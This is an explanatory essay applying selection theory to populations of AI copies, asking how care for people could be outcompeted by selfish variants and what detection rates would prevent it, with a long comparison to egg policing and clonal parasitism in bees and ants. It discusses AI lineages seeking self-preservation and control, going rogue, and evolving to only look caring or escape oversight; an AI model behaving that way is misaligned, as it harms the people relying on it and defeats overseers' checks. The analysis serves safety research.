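# Keeping Caring Dispositions from Being Outcompeted Across Many AI Copies

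## How selection among AI copies could remove care for people

Selection among AI copies is one way a population of AI systems could stop caring about people without anyone intending it. Because an AI system is software, whoever runs it can run many copies at once. Suppose all the copies care about people at first, but some come to give people's welfare less weight than others do. If the less caring copies are copied more often, the caring ones make up a smaller share of the population after each round of copying and may eventually disappear. This can happen even if very few individual copies ever change character.

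Biologists call this kind of change selection. Some types leave more copies than others, and the population shifts towards them. A type's fitness is its rate of copying relative to other types. Here, a selfish type is an agent that uses resources to spread itself that a caring agent would use to help people, whether or not it has feelings or a plan.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. They list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents go wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a report by OpenAI that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. Philosophers disagree about how good a guide natural selection is to AI development, as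 Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine?*, but the arithmetic below assumes only that copies differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates.

### Hinton's proposal and the meaning of care

The best-known proposal for a caring AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Hinton said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and does not expect people to dominate something much cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

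A superintelligent AI could presumably rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct. Hinton argues that it won't want to, in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Most mothers would refuse the chance to stop minding the sound of crying, because they can see what would happen to the baby. An agent judges a change to its values by the values it has now, so an agent that cares has a reason to keep caring.

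That is a reasonable argument about what one agent would choose, but it does not settle what happens to a population. Hinton said in Las Vegas that "most of them" would not want to lose the instinct, which leaves room for a few that do lose it. The outcome then depends on which AIs leave more copies. Hinton offered a partial answer in the interview with Zhao, suggesting that if one AI mother went rogue, the others might keep it under control, roughly as honeybee workers do when they destroy one another's eggs. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a 2026 summit in New York, Hinton compared the race between AI companies with the rivalry between bands of chimps that shaped human nature, and expected it to produce beings that are not nice to us. The magazine Noema attributes a harsher version to Hinton, in which an evolutionary culling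 among competing superintelligences favours the most aggressive.

From here on, "caring disposition" means a lasting tendency to give weight to people's welfare even when doing so leaves the agent with fewer resources or copies. An AI that helps people only when it benefits from helping has no caring disposition in this sense, and selection doesn't threaten its helpfulness as long as the benefit continues. The definition leaves open whether the AI feels anything.

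Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, uses a stricter standard, on which care must come before the machine's own reward, however large that reward becomes. Balogh builds this into small networks in a toy world where people get thirsty and ask for water. A veto first removes the actions that would do avoidable harm, and the network then picks the remaining action it values most. As long as the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected, no growth in the network's own reward overrides the care. Balogh also proves that a learner whose inputs and objective do not depend on what happens to other people will learn exactly the same behaviour if someone swaps the labels for harmful and harmless. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective. Balogh has no general result on Hinton's claim that a caring system would choose to stay that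 way. The guarantees also apply to one network at a time, so they do not cover how that network would fare against rivals that put no effort into fetching water for people.

### What a copy inherits, and who makes the copies

A copy is one running instance of an AI, and a lineage is a copy together with all the copies made from it. A copy can inherit a disposition through its weights (the numbers set by training in its neural network), its instructions (the standing text that describes its job and how it should behave), and its memory files (the notes that it or its predecessors have kept). A computer duplicates all three exactly unless something changes them. But developers retrain weights or distil them, which means training a new model on an old one's outputs. Users and agents rewrite instructions, and memory files grow with use. Any inherited change in disposition counts as a mutation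 here, whether it happened by accident or because somebody edited a prompt. Two copies with identical weights can therefore belong to different types, and a developer who protects only the weights leaves the instructions and memory files open to mutation.

Which copies get made depends on who is choosing and what they look at. The chooser may be a company that keeps the version with the best sales, a user who passes on a prompt that works, or an agent with permission to start other agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tests a very simple selection rule on 20 agents that sell answers to arithmetic problems. Each agent's instructions are a mutated version of one bland sentence about being an AI assistant for an arithmetic service. When an agent goes bankrupt, its replacement gets a mutated copy of a parent's instructions. The parent is drawn at random from the five most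 profitable agents or, in a comparison condition, from the whole population. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

Users can also do the selecting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision and tend to imitate users whose assistants perform better. With moderate selection and a steady, low rate of mutation, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix and never becomes uniform. If care makes an assistant perform slightly worse on the measure users watch, users in such a model would select against care by copying whatever performs best, even if they don't dislike care itself.

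### Hamilton's rule

Animals do pay costs for one another, and the standard explanation of much of this is kinship. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a trait that makes its bearer help another individual. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring (or copies), and r is their relatedness.

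Relatedness measures how much more likely than average two individuals are to share an inherited trait, so a trait that everyone has contributes nothing to it. Suppose 90% of a population of AI copies care about people, and a caring copy's own direct copy has a 99% chance of caring. That is 9 percentage points above the average, out of a possible 10, so relatedness (r) is 0.9. A copy picked at random has only the average 90% chance of caring, so its relatedness to the caring copy is zero, however similar their weights are. The online essay *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* traces human empathy partly to kinship, arguing that most people our ancestors met shared genetic material with them. A commenter replied that humans and chimps share 98% of their genetic material, yet this produces no kin altruism between the two species. Kin altruism depends on the chance that the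 other individual also carries a rare variant if you do.

Under this rule, selection can readily favour AI copies that help each other, because copies from the same lineage can be very closely related. People carry none of an AI's weights, instructions or memory, so helping a person adds no copies of the caring type. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and selection disfavours care for people if it reduces the carer's own copying at all. Kinship could even work against such care, if a lineage gains by taking something from people and giving it to its own members.

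The essay is pessimistic because of the missing kinship and a second difference between humans and AIs. Humans have similar brains, so watching a friend in distress evokes an overlapping response in the watcher. The commenters reasonably object that two random members of a hunter-gatherer band are related by perhaps 1 or 2%, far too little for kinship to explain how much they cooperate. Human care for non-relatives must therefore have had other support, and care in an AI population might too.

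The obvious candidate is what people give back. People supply AI systems with electricity, money and repairs, and an AI population that treats them well may get more of all three. Lo and Zhao show why this is not enough. If the benefits that caring AI brings to humanity flow back to every AI lineage alike, the selfish lineages collect them too without having paid. Only a return that people aim at the caring lineages can change which type spreads. A small calculation makes the point. Say people give a bonus worth b extra copies to a caring copy with probability h, and by mistake to a selfish copy with probability m. Caring copies come out ahead when

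(h − m)b > c

If caring lowers a copy's reproductive success by 5% and a reward from people raises it by 10%, people have to reward caring copies at least 50 percentage points more often than selfish ones to keep them from being outcompeted. If people reward both equally often, no reward is large enough to do this. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. Lo and Zhao use the same analogy to derive a condition in a fuller model, where people help AI systems mainly by restoring them after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once.

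### Selection within groups and between groups

AI copies usually run in groups, such as one company's fleet of agents, and selection within groups can work against selection between them. Suppose two companies run 100 copies each, and 80 copies care about people at the first company but only 20 do at the second. In each fleet, caring copies leave 5% fewer successors than selfish ones, so the caring share falls to about 79% at the first company and 19% at the second. But customers prefer the first company, which doubles its fleet while the second stays the same size. The caring share across both companies therefore rises from 50% to about 59%.

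The rise cannot go on by itself. Once the first fleet makes up almost the whole population, selection between fleets has little variation left to act on, and the loss inside the fleet continues. Differences between fleets return if companies start each new fleet from a single copy, because each fleet then begins nearly uniform and nearly all the variation lies between fleets.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, gives a simple model of the balance. Each individual has a tendency z to compete with its neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is the average of that tendency in its group. An individual's share of the group's output is z/g, so it always pays to be a little more competitive than the neighbours. The output of the whole group is 1 − g, because effort spent on beating neighbours is lost to production. Fitness is the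 product of the two:

w = (z/g)(1 − g)

The pressures cancel where competitiveness equals 1 − r, where r is the fraction of total variation that lies between groups. At r = 0.8, competitiveness settles at 0.2. Frank shows that r is also the relatedness of group members, so the kinship view and the group view give the same answer.

Restrained groups gain little from their restraint if outside limits, such as a fixed allotment of chips, hold all groups to a similar size. For example, under Frank's formula for this case, competitiveness at r = 0.8 rises from 0.2 to about 0.71 if a group's restraint has only a tenth of its former effect on its output. Selection inside groups also dominates more when more rounds of copying take place inside them for each round of competition between them. It would therefore dominate among agents that can start other agents within minutes, at companies that win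 or lose customers over months.

Frank's model also covers only restraint towards other members of the group. Selection between groups favours fleets that grow, so it favours care for people only where that care makes a fleet grow faster by winning people's business or permission.

### The Price equation

Care can also disappear with no help from selection, if copying is faulty. The Price equation, which George Price published in the 1970s, separates the two causes. Let z be the amount of some trait in an individual and w the individual's fitness. Write Z and W for their averages over the population, and ΔZ for the change in the average trait from one round to the next. Then

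W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The first term on the right, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part of the change due to selection. It is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The second term is the part due to imperfect transmission. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is the average over the population, weighted toward individuals that leave more copies.

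Frank (2012) derives the Price equation in a few lines of algebra in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The first is the change caused by shifts in the proportions of the types, with each type held fixed, and the second is the change caused by descendants differing from their ancestors. Critics have called the equation a tautology because the two terms always add up to the total change. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity and defends it as a way of separating causes. It cannot forecast many rounds ahead without further assumptions about how fitness and copying work. The equation can also be applied at more than one level. If the individuals in it are groups, selection within the groups appears in the second term, as a kind of faulty copying of the group.

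Let z be 1 for a caring copy and 0 for a selfish one, so Z is the share of copies that care. In each round, new copies replace all the old ones. Selfish copies have fitness 1 and caring copies have fitness 0.95, so caring copies are copied 5% less than selfish ones.

Suppose first that copying is perfect, so the second term is zero, and that 99% of the population cares. There are then 99 caring copies for every selfish one, and each round multiplies that ratio by 0.95. The two types are equally common when 99 × 0.95ⁿ = 1, which gives n = 89.6, or about 90 rounds. The decline is hard to notice at first. The caring share falls from 99% to 98.95% in the first round and is still about 91% after 45 rounds, but it drops to 50% by round 90 and 1% by round 180. Starting with one selfish copy in a million delays the halfway point only to about round 270. The time this takes depends on the length of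 a round. Ninety releases of a new model would take many years, while agents that start other agents might complete ninety rounds in an afternoon.

The next example adds faulty copying. Caring copies make up 90% of the population and again have 5% lower fitness, but now 1% of the copies made from them lose the trait. No selfish copy regains it. Average fitness W is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955. The covariance term is −0.0045, and dividing by W gives a loss of 0.47 percentage points through selection. The transmission term is 0.9 × 0.95 × (−0.01) = −0.00855, and dividing by W gives a loss of 0.90 points through faulty copying. The caring share falls from 90% to about 88.6% in one round, with faulty copying causing almost two thirds of the fall.

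Copying errors cause most of the decline at first, but selection accounts for more of it as the decline continues. Selection acts on differences between copies, and there are few differences when nearly all of them care about people. With these figures, selection becomes the larger cause once the caring share drops below 81%. An operator who sees care declining in a young population may therefore do more good by checking that copies are faithful than by punishing selfish ones. Later, punishing selfish copies may do more good.

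### How much detection is enough

Faithful copying alone cannot save care while care has a cost, since a single selfish lineage is enough to start the decline. Something has to lower the fitness of selfish types. Any arrangement that does so counts here as enforcement, and the simplest is a check before copying. In every round an inspector examines each copy, recognises a selfish one with probability d, and never allows a copy it has recognised as selfish to be copied again. Selfish fitness drops from 1 to 1 − d. Caring fitness is 1 − c. Caring copies multiply faster if 1 − c > 1 − d, which is to say if

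d > c

If caring reduces a copy's successors by 5%, the inspector has to catch more than one in twenty selfish copies per round to make a caring population evolutionarily stable, meaning that it returns to its former state after a few selfish copies appear. This low detection rate is enough because a detected copy leaves no successors. If detection only cut a copy's successors by a tenth, the inspector would have to catch more than half of all selfish copies in every round.

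Inspectors also make the opposite mistake. Let f be the probability that a caring copy fails the check and loses its chance to be copied. Caring fitness becomes (1 − c)(1 − f), and the condition becomes

d > c + f − cf

Wrongly excluding caring copies adds to their disadvantage. If caring already puts copies at a 5% disadvantage, a false-alarm rate of 2% raises the detection rate needed from 5% to 6.9%, and a rate of 10% raises it to 14.5%. A stricter inspector who catches more selfish copies by flagging more copies of every kind may therefore leave caring copies worse off. An inspector who flags both types at the same rate doesn't help caring copies, however many copies are excluded.

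Even when detection exceeds the threshold, many selfish copies can remain if copying is faulty, because new ones keep arising. Their share settles where enforcement removes them as fast as mutation supplies them. Frank gives the standard result that a harmful gene's frequency at this balance is the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against it. Suppose caring reduces a copy's reproduction by 5%, 1% of copying is faulty, and there are no false alarms. A detection rate of 6% exceeds the threshold, but it leaves selfish copies at a disadvantage of only about 1%, so they make up about 95% of the population at the balance. Their share falls to about 6% with 20% detection and about 2% with 50%.

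The argument so far treats d as fixed, but selfish types can also change. A variant that is harder to recognise has a lower d than its relatives, so it leaves more copies than they do under strict inspection. Lo and Zhao find that penalties must be strong enough to make selfishness unprofitable, but that if people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour lineages that only look caring or that escape control.

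## Honeybee workers that destroy each other's eggs

A honeybee colony consists of one queen, tens of thousands of workers and, for part of the year, some males. The workers, who are the queen's daughters, feed the young, build the comb and gather food, while the queen lays nearly all the eggs. Workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and a few of them lay eggs. Other workers eat most of these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. It is the closest natural parallel to Hinton's idea that AI mothers could restrain a rogue among them. Biologists have measured how well it works and argued at length about why it exists.

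The conflict is over whose sons the colony rears. In bees, ants and wasps, fertilised eggs grow into females, with a set of chromosomes from each parent, while unfertilised eggs grow into males, with a single set from the mother. Because of this system, called haplodiploidy, a worker that has never mated can still have sons. But a colony can rear only so many males, so a worker's son takes food and space that would otherwise have gone to a son of the queen or of another worker.

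### Brothers, nephews and the number of mates

Whether selection favours policing depends partly on how closely a worker is related to the males involved. Within a family, her relatedness to another bee is the chance that it shares any given gene of hers through recent descent.

A worker passes half of her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. Half of her genes came from her father, and her brothers have none of these because they have no father. The other half came from the queen, and a given brother has a 1/2 chance of inheriting each of these too. Her relatedness to a brother is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

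How closely a worker is related to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A male has only one set of chromosomes and gives all of it to every daughter. Two workers with the same father therefore share all their paternal genes and, on average, half their maternal ones, so their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If they have different fathers, they share only the maternal part, and their relatedness is 1/4. Since a worker passes on half her genes, her sister's relatedness to her son is 3/8 if the two workers are full sisters and 1/8 if they are half-sisters.

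Suppose the queen has mated with k males, each of which has fathered the same number of workers. Another worker is then a full sister with probability 1/k, and the average relatedness to other workers' sons is

(1/k)(3/8) + (1 − 1/k)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

A worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for a brother in place of a nephew. Her relatedness to a brother is 1/4, and her average relatedness to a nephew is 1/8 + 1/(4k), where k is the number of males the queen has mated with. Her genes therefore gain from the exchange if k > 2. If the queen has had one mate, the average for nephews is 3/8, and the worker does better to leave the egg alone. With two mates it makes no difference. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and at k = 10 the average for nephews is only 0.15.

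The entomologist C. K. Starr suggested this in 1984, and in 1988 Francis Ratnieks confirmed it with a model of a policing gene spreading through a population. Nobody had yet seen workers single out each other's eggs, and Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, count worker policing among the behaviours that kinship theory predicted in advance. If some males father more workers than others, k is the effective number of mates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each male's share of the workers. A queen whose two mates father 90% and 10% of the workers has an effective number of about 1.2.

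The same figures explain why the conflict never goes away. A worker is more closely related to her own son than to any brother or nephew, so her genes would do best if she laid eggs herself and destroyed everyone else's. The queen is related by 1/2 to her sons and by 1/4 to her daughters' sons, so she gains from stopping workers from reproducing, however many times she has mated.

### The egg-removal experiments

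In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction on honeybees. They put male eggs from workers and from queens into colonies that had a queen, and counted how many were left after 24 hours. Nine of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7%), compared with 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%), so a queen's egg was about 67 times as likely to survive. These counts come from a later tally by Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), who list 24 trials in 20 colonies.

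More than half of the queens' eggs also disappeared, and the counts don't show how many the policing workers removed by mistake and how many were damaged in handling. Other trials in the same tally lasted three days, and in those 80% of queen-laid eggs survived but only 2% of worker-laid eggs did. Policing workers probably make fewer mistakes in an undisturbed hive than the 1989 figure suggests.

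Experiments with transplanted eggs don't show how often workers lay in a normal colony. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, collected 1,950 newly laid eggs from four full-sized colonies and used an enzyme that varies between bees to tell which eggs could not be the queen's. Workers laid about 7% of the male eggs, though the data fit anything from 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. When Visscher placed worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies, they disappeared at about 2.6% a minute, so half were gone within 27 minutes.

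Very few workers lay these eggs, perhaps one in 10,000. Visscher describes the outcome as a stalemate, in which some workers keep laying eggs and others keep removing them. This resembles the balance between mutation and enforcement among AI copies.

Policing workers also have limited time to act. Their removal of eggs must slow before hatching, about three days after laying, because at the initial rate practically no worker's son would grow up, and a few do. Perhaps the difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs fades, or workers become less choosy about older eggs. Once the larvae have hatched, workers treat the queen's offspring and other workers' offspring alike.

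### Voluntary and enforced altruism

Policing explains why few workers' sons survive, but it does not by itself explain why so few workers try to have any. Kinship alone might explain this restraint, since a worker that rears her mother's offspring spreads many of her own genes. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers call altruism voluntary if selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if it depends on coercion. They then calculate how much altruism kinship alone could produce.

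Imagine a colony without policing in which e workers lay eggs and do nothing else, while w workers do all the work. If one more worker switches to laying, her sons replace about 1/e of the colony's males, but the colony's output falls by about 1/w. Laying pays while few others do it, and stops paying as the number of layers grows. In a large colony where workers have relatedness r to each other, the share of workers that lay settles at

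(1 − r)/(1 + r)

The predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen mates once (r = 0.75), 33% if she mates twice (r = 0.5) and 54% for the honeybee (r = 0.3). In honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs. Kinship would keep a little under half of honeybee workers from laying, so something else must stop nearly all the others.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine species of wasp with the honeybee. They measured how effective policing was by the percentage by which a worker-laid egg's chance of survival fell below a queen-laid egg's, so 100% means that no worker-laid egg survives. They counted a worker as reproductive if her ovaries held an egg at least half the size of a mature one. The table gives their figures for six of the ten species.

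| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 12% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9% | 14% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |

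Across all ten species, fewer workers were reproductive where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). Workers laid more eggs in species where they were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), apparently because close relatives police each other less. If workers held back out of voluntary altruism, we would expect closer relatives to lay fewer eggs. Both correlations held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for the species' shared ancestry.

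Ten species is a small sample, and the correlation could have some other cause. But colonies that have lost their queen provide a check, because policing stops in them. In these colonies the effect of relatedness reverses (−0.79), and more closely related workers are more restrained, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The honeybee goes from the most restrained of the ten species to the least, with 36% of workers laying eggs. That is below the 54% calculated for purely voluntary altruism, but much closer to it than the share in colonies with a queen, which is hundreds of times smaller.

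This doesn't require a worker to know that her eggs will be eaten. Workers that put effort into doomed eggs pass on fewer genes than workers that rear their siblings, so the tendency to lay becomes rarer over many generations. Policing therefore removes selfishly laid eggs now and also makes later generations less inclined to lay. Some ants act more directly on the worker herself by attacking a nestmate that lays, and her ovaries may shrink as a result.

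Adult bees use food to enforce a second kind of restraint. A female larva can become a queen or a worker, and her genes would often do better if she became a queen. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, about half of honeybee larvae would become queens if they were free to choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers give most larvae a small cell and too little food. In the stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, each larva grows up with enough food for either role, in a sealed cell where adults cannot interfere. Ratnieks and colleagues calculated that 20% of these larvae should become queens, and the observed average is 21 or 22%. The adults kill nearly all the surplus queens soon after they emerge, but this works much less well than controlling food at the start. It does not stop the overproduction, presumably because a young queen still has some chance of heading a colony.

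### Why the police bother

On the relatedness hypothesis, workers benefit from policing when the queen has mated with more than two males. This assumes that policing changes only whose sons grow up. But laying workers may also harm the colony. They spend time laying eggs and fighting over rank that they could have spent foraging and feeding the young, and together they may lay more male eggs than the colony can rear. On the efficiency hypothesis, workers benefit from policing because it prevents this damage, and they can benefit even if the queen has mated only once.

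On either account, a worker that destroys a nestmate's egg benefits, through either closer relatives or a more productive colony. Hinton's suggestion about rogue AIs needs a similar benefit, because copies that put effort into policing on people's behalf must leave at least as many successors as copies that leave the policing to others.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the relatedness hypothesis with genetic data on the parentage of males in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). For each species they calculated whether workers were more closely related to other workers' sons or to the queen's. The hypothesis predicts that workers will produce many of the males in species where they are more closely related to workers' sons, and hardly any where they are more closely related to the queen's. Hammond and Keller found no significant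 link after allowing for shared ancestry, and the weak trend in their data was opposite to the prediction. Workers were more closely related to workers' sons in 43 of the species, but in 30 of these they still produced less than 10% of the males. In the European hornet, whose queens usually mate once, workers destroy each other's eggs so thoroughly that the queen produces all the males.

Hammond and Keller concluded that the loss of colony efficiency from worker reproduction must be an important reason for policing. However, they had no measurements of that loss across the 50 species, so their case rests largely on the failure of the relatedness explanation. Their sample gave them a good chance of detecting a large effect of relatedness but a poorer chance of detecting a moderate one, and they say that relatedness may act together with the loss of efficiency.

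Defenders of the relatedness hypothesis responded with data from more species. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that across 90 species, workers' sons make up an average of 0.14% of males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they are more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss, but even in the second group the queen produces most of the males. Relatedness cannot explain that, though efficiency might. The two analyses conflict less than the dispute suggests.

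Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that policing in singly mated species needs further explanation. It may force laying workers back to work, or shift the colony's investment towards females. In some species the police lay eggs themselves, so they also remove competitors. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject the proposal that honeybee police only remove eggs that would have died anyway, because workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone and colonies without a queen successfully rear large numbers of workers' sons.

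The cleanest test would compare colonies of one species whose queens have mated different numbers of times. An early study of the Saxon wasp made this comparison and found policing in colonies with multiply mated queens but none in colonies with singly mated ones. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016) note in *Evolution of worker policing* that the study covered only nine colonies and that a later group found no such difference.

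### Small changes in efficiency

Olejarz and colleagues also modeled mathematically the spread of a gene that makes workers police, in colonies whose queens mate any number of times. In the model, policing can raise or lower the colony's output of new queens and males. If it has no effect on output, the model reproduces the old result that the gene spreads when queens mate three times, is neutral when they mate twice, and does not spread when they mate once. Olejarz and colleagues argue that an effect of exactly zero is unrealistic, because police spend energy, destroy potential offspring and sometimes make mistakes, but may also save the colony from waste.

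Take queens that mate once, and suppose that the queen produces all the males if every worker polices. Let q be the queen's share of the males if only half the workers police. Write E₁ and E½ for the colony's output when all or half of its workers police, compared with an output of 1 when none do. A rare, dominant policing gene then spreads if

E₁ > 2(2 − E½) / ((1 + q)E½)

In an example from Olejarz and colleagues, q is 0.99, and colony output rises by 0.1% when half the workers police and by 0.31% when all of them do. That is enough for policing to evolve in a species where relatedness alone would rule it out. When the queen mates three times, policing can't spread if output falls by about 0.1% when a third of the workers police and 0.2% when half of them do. Field biologists would struggle to measure differences this small, and reliable data on how policing affects output are scarce.

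Very small efficiency effects can overturn the relatedness prediction, but only if a partial police force is already highly effective. The values of q in these examples make half a force almost as good as a full one. Suppose instead that the queen produces only 75% of the males when half a force is at work (q = 0.75), and that output rises in proportion to the number of police. By the same formula, policing in a singly mated species must then raise colony output by nearly 7% before the gene can spread, compared with about 0.25% when q is 0.99.

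In the model, policing can spread when rare but fail to take over, so police and non-police coexist indefinitely. A greater benefit to the colony from policing can even result in fewer police. If colonies in which only half the workers police do very well, a gene for not policing can spread among the police, because it first has an effect in those colonies.

Olejarz and colleagues reasonably object that biologists have counted policing in multiply mated species as support for the relatedness hypothesis while explaining away policing in singly mated ones. But the pattern they cite still needs explaining, since researchers have found policing in every multiply mated species they have studied and in only about 20% of the singly mated ones. Relatedness is the obvious candidate, even if efficiency explains many individual cases.

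A related dispute is about whether single mating favours workers that voluntarily give up laying eggs. An earlier model by the same group had found that single mating did not consistently promote such sterility. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced this result to the assumption that a gene makes its carriers either completely sterile or not sterile at all. When they allowed genes with partial effects, single mating always favoured the spread of altruistic sterility, as kinship theory predicts. This supports the theory for voluntary sterility, but it does not show that policing is insensitive to its effect on the colony, because policing is a different trait that single mating tends to inhibit.

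### How the police recognise an egg

Policing ants use chemistry to tell a worker's egg from a queen's. An established queen's eggs are coated with hydrocarbons, waxy compounds that also cover her body and indicate her fertility. Workers' eggs lack most of this coating. In the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers destroy fewer worker-laid eggs if researchers first coat the eggs with the queen's hydrocarbons. Policing workers therefore detect an egg's parentage only indirectly, through a coating that usually comes from the queen.

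This method has a weakness in young colonies. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave workers of this species eggs from different sources. After 24 hours, the median survival of worker-laid eggs was 0% in colonies with more than 1,000 workers and 90% in colonies with 60 to 80. A young queen lays slowly, and her eggs do not yet have the coating of an established queen's, so they are chemically almost the same as workers' eggs. Workers from large colonies destroy a young queen's eggs as readily as a worker's. If workers in a small colony applied the same standard, they would destroy their own queen's eggs.

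Moore and Liebig favour a second explanation, which may also be true. A small colony can easily fail, and a worker that laid eggs in it would sacrifice the colony's growth for a few males. Workers therefore gain little from laying while the colony is small, so there is nothing to police. The queen has mated only once, so relatedness does not change as the colony grows and cannot explain why policing appears later.

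Experience also changes which eggs policing workers accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes experiments on groups of ant workers kept without a queen and given queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs. At the start, at most 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day in these groups. By the ninth week, 77% survived in groups used to worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in groups given queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups given none. If policing workers learn partly from what is around them, they can become more tolerant just as the number of selfish individuals grows. An AI inspector that learned what was normal from the copies it inspected could have the same problem.

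Policing has drawbacks even when workers are good at telling eggs apart. Each egg that police eat is one fewer potential offspring, though eating it recovers some of the nutrients. Inspection takes time away from other work, and a colony may reach a point where extra police add more wasted effort and mistakes than protection. The egg-removal trials give a rough idea of how much the losses vary. In the tree wasp, 96% of queen-laid eggs but only 9% of worker-laid eggs survived a 16-hour trial. In the German wasp, no worker-laid eggs survived a two-day trial, and 68% of queen-laid eggs were also lost. Handling may have caused some of those losses.

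### Colonies without a queen

Queens do some of the enforcing. In small colonies, a queen can attack laying workers or eat their eggs. In large colonies, she relies on chemicals that limit the growth of workers' ovaries. Biologists disagree about whether these chemicals coerce the workers or only signal that a fertile queen is present.

Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, propose a test of whether the queen's chemical is coercive or an honest signal. The test is whether a mutation that makes workers immune to the chemical, so that they lay again, would spread. If it would, the chemical was coercing them against their genetic interests. If not, the workers were better off responding to it, and it was an honest signal. In their model, a gene that makes queens suppress worker reproduction can spread even if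 it harms the colony, regardless of how many times queens mate. For example, if suppression raises the proportion of males that are the queen's sons from half to all, the gene can spread as long as colony output falls by less than about 14%.

When a honeybee queen dies and the colony fails to replace her, both her chemicals and the policing disappear. Workers no longer have brothers to rear in place of nephews, so they would gain nothing by continuing to destroy eggs. Worker reproduction peaks about a month after the queen is lost. The colony keeps working, but less efficiently, because the egg-laying workers fight each other and produce more eggs than the colony can raise.

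Ratnieks and colleagues report that hornet workers go further and reverse the rule when their colony has no queen, accepting worker-laid eggs and rejecting queen-laid ones. Hornets do not replace a dead queen, so a queen's egg in such a nest probably comes from an intruder. In both honeybees and hornets, the orphaned workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out.

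## Selfish lineages in bees and ants that clone themselves

An ordinary honeybee worker that escapes policing leaves a few sons at most. In one subspecies of honeybee and a few species of ants, workers that have never mated can produce daughters almost identical to themselves. A single worker can therefore found a lineage and pass on any selfish trait intact. Among animals that live in groups, these insects are the closest match to a population of AI copies.

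### The Cape honeybee lineage

The Cape honeybee lives in the far south of South Africa. As a Cape worker's unfertilised egg develops, it forms nuclei, two of which fuse. This gives the egg a double set of chromosomes, so it grows into a female instead of a male. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that over 99% of workers' eggs develop this way in Cape bees, compared with under 1% in honeybees whose workers normally have sons.

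A Cape worker therefore gains more from laying than an ordinary honeybee worker does, because she is related by almost 1 to her daughter, while an ordinary worker is related by 1/2 to her son. Her nestmates also have less reason to stop her. Her daughters are almost copies of her, and she is herself a daughter of the queen, so other workers are on average as closely related to her daughters as to the queen's. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, therefore expected Cape workers to police each other little or not at all.

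Cape workers do far more damage in the colonies of other subspecies. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) dates the first description of Cape workers taking over such a colony to 1912. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape colonies to northern South Africa, home of the African honeybee subspecies, and Cape workers took over an estimated 30,000 colonies there. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that thousands of colonies have been lost each year since, and puts the parasites' range at about 275,000 square kilometres.

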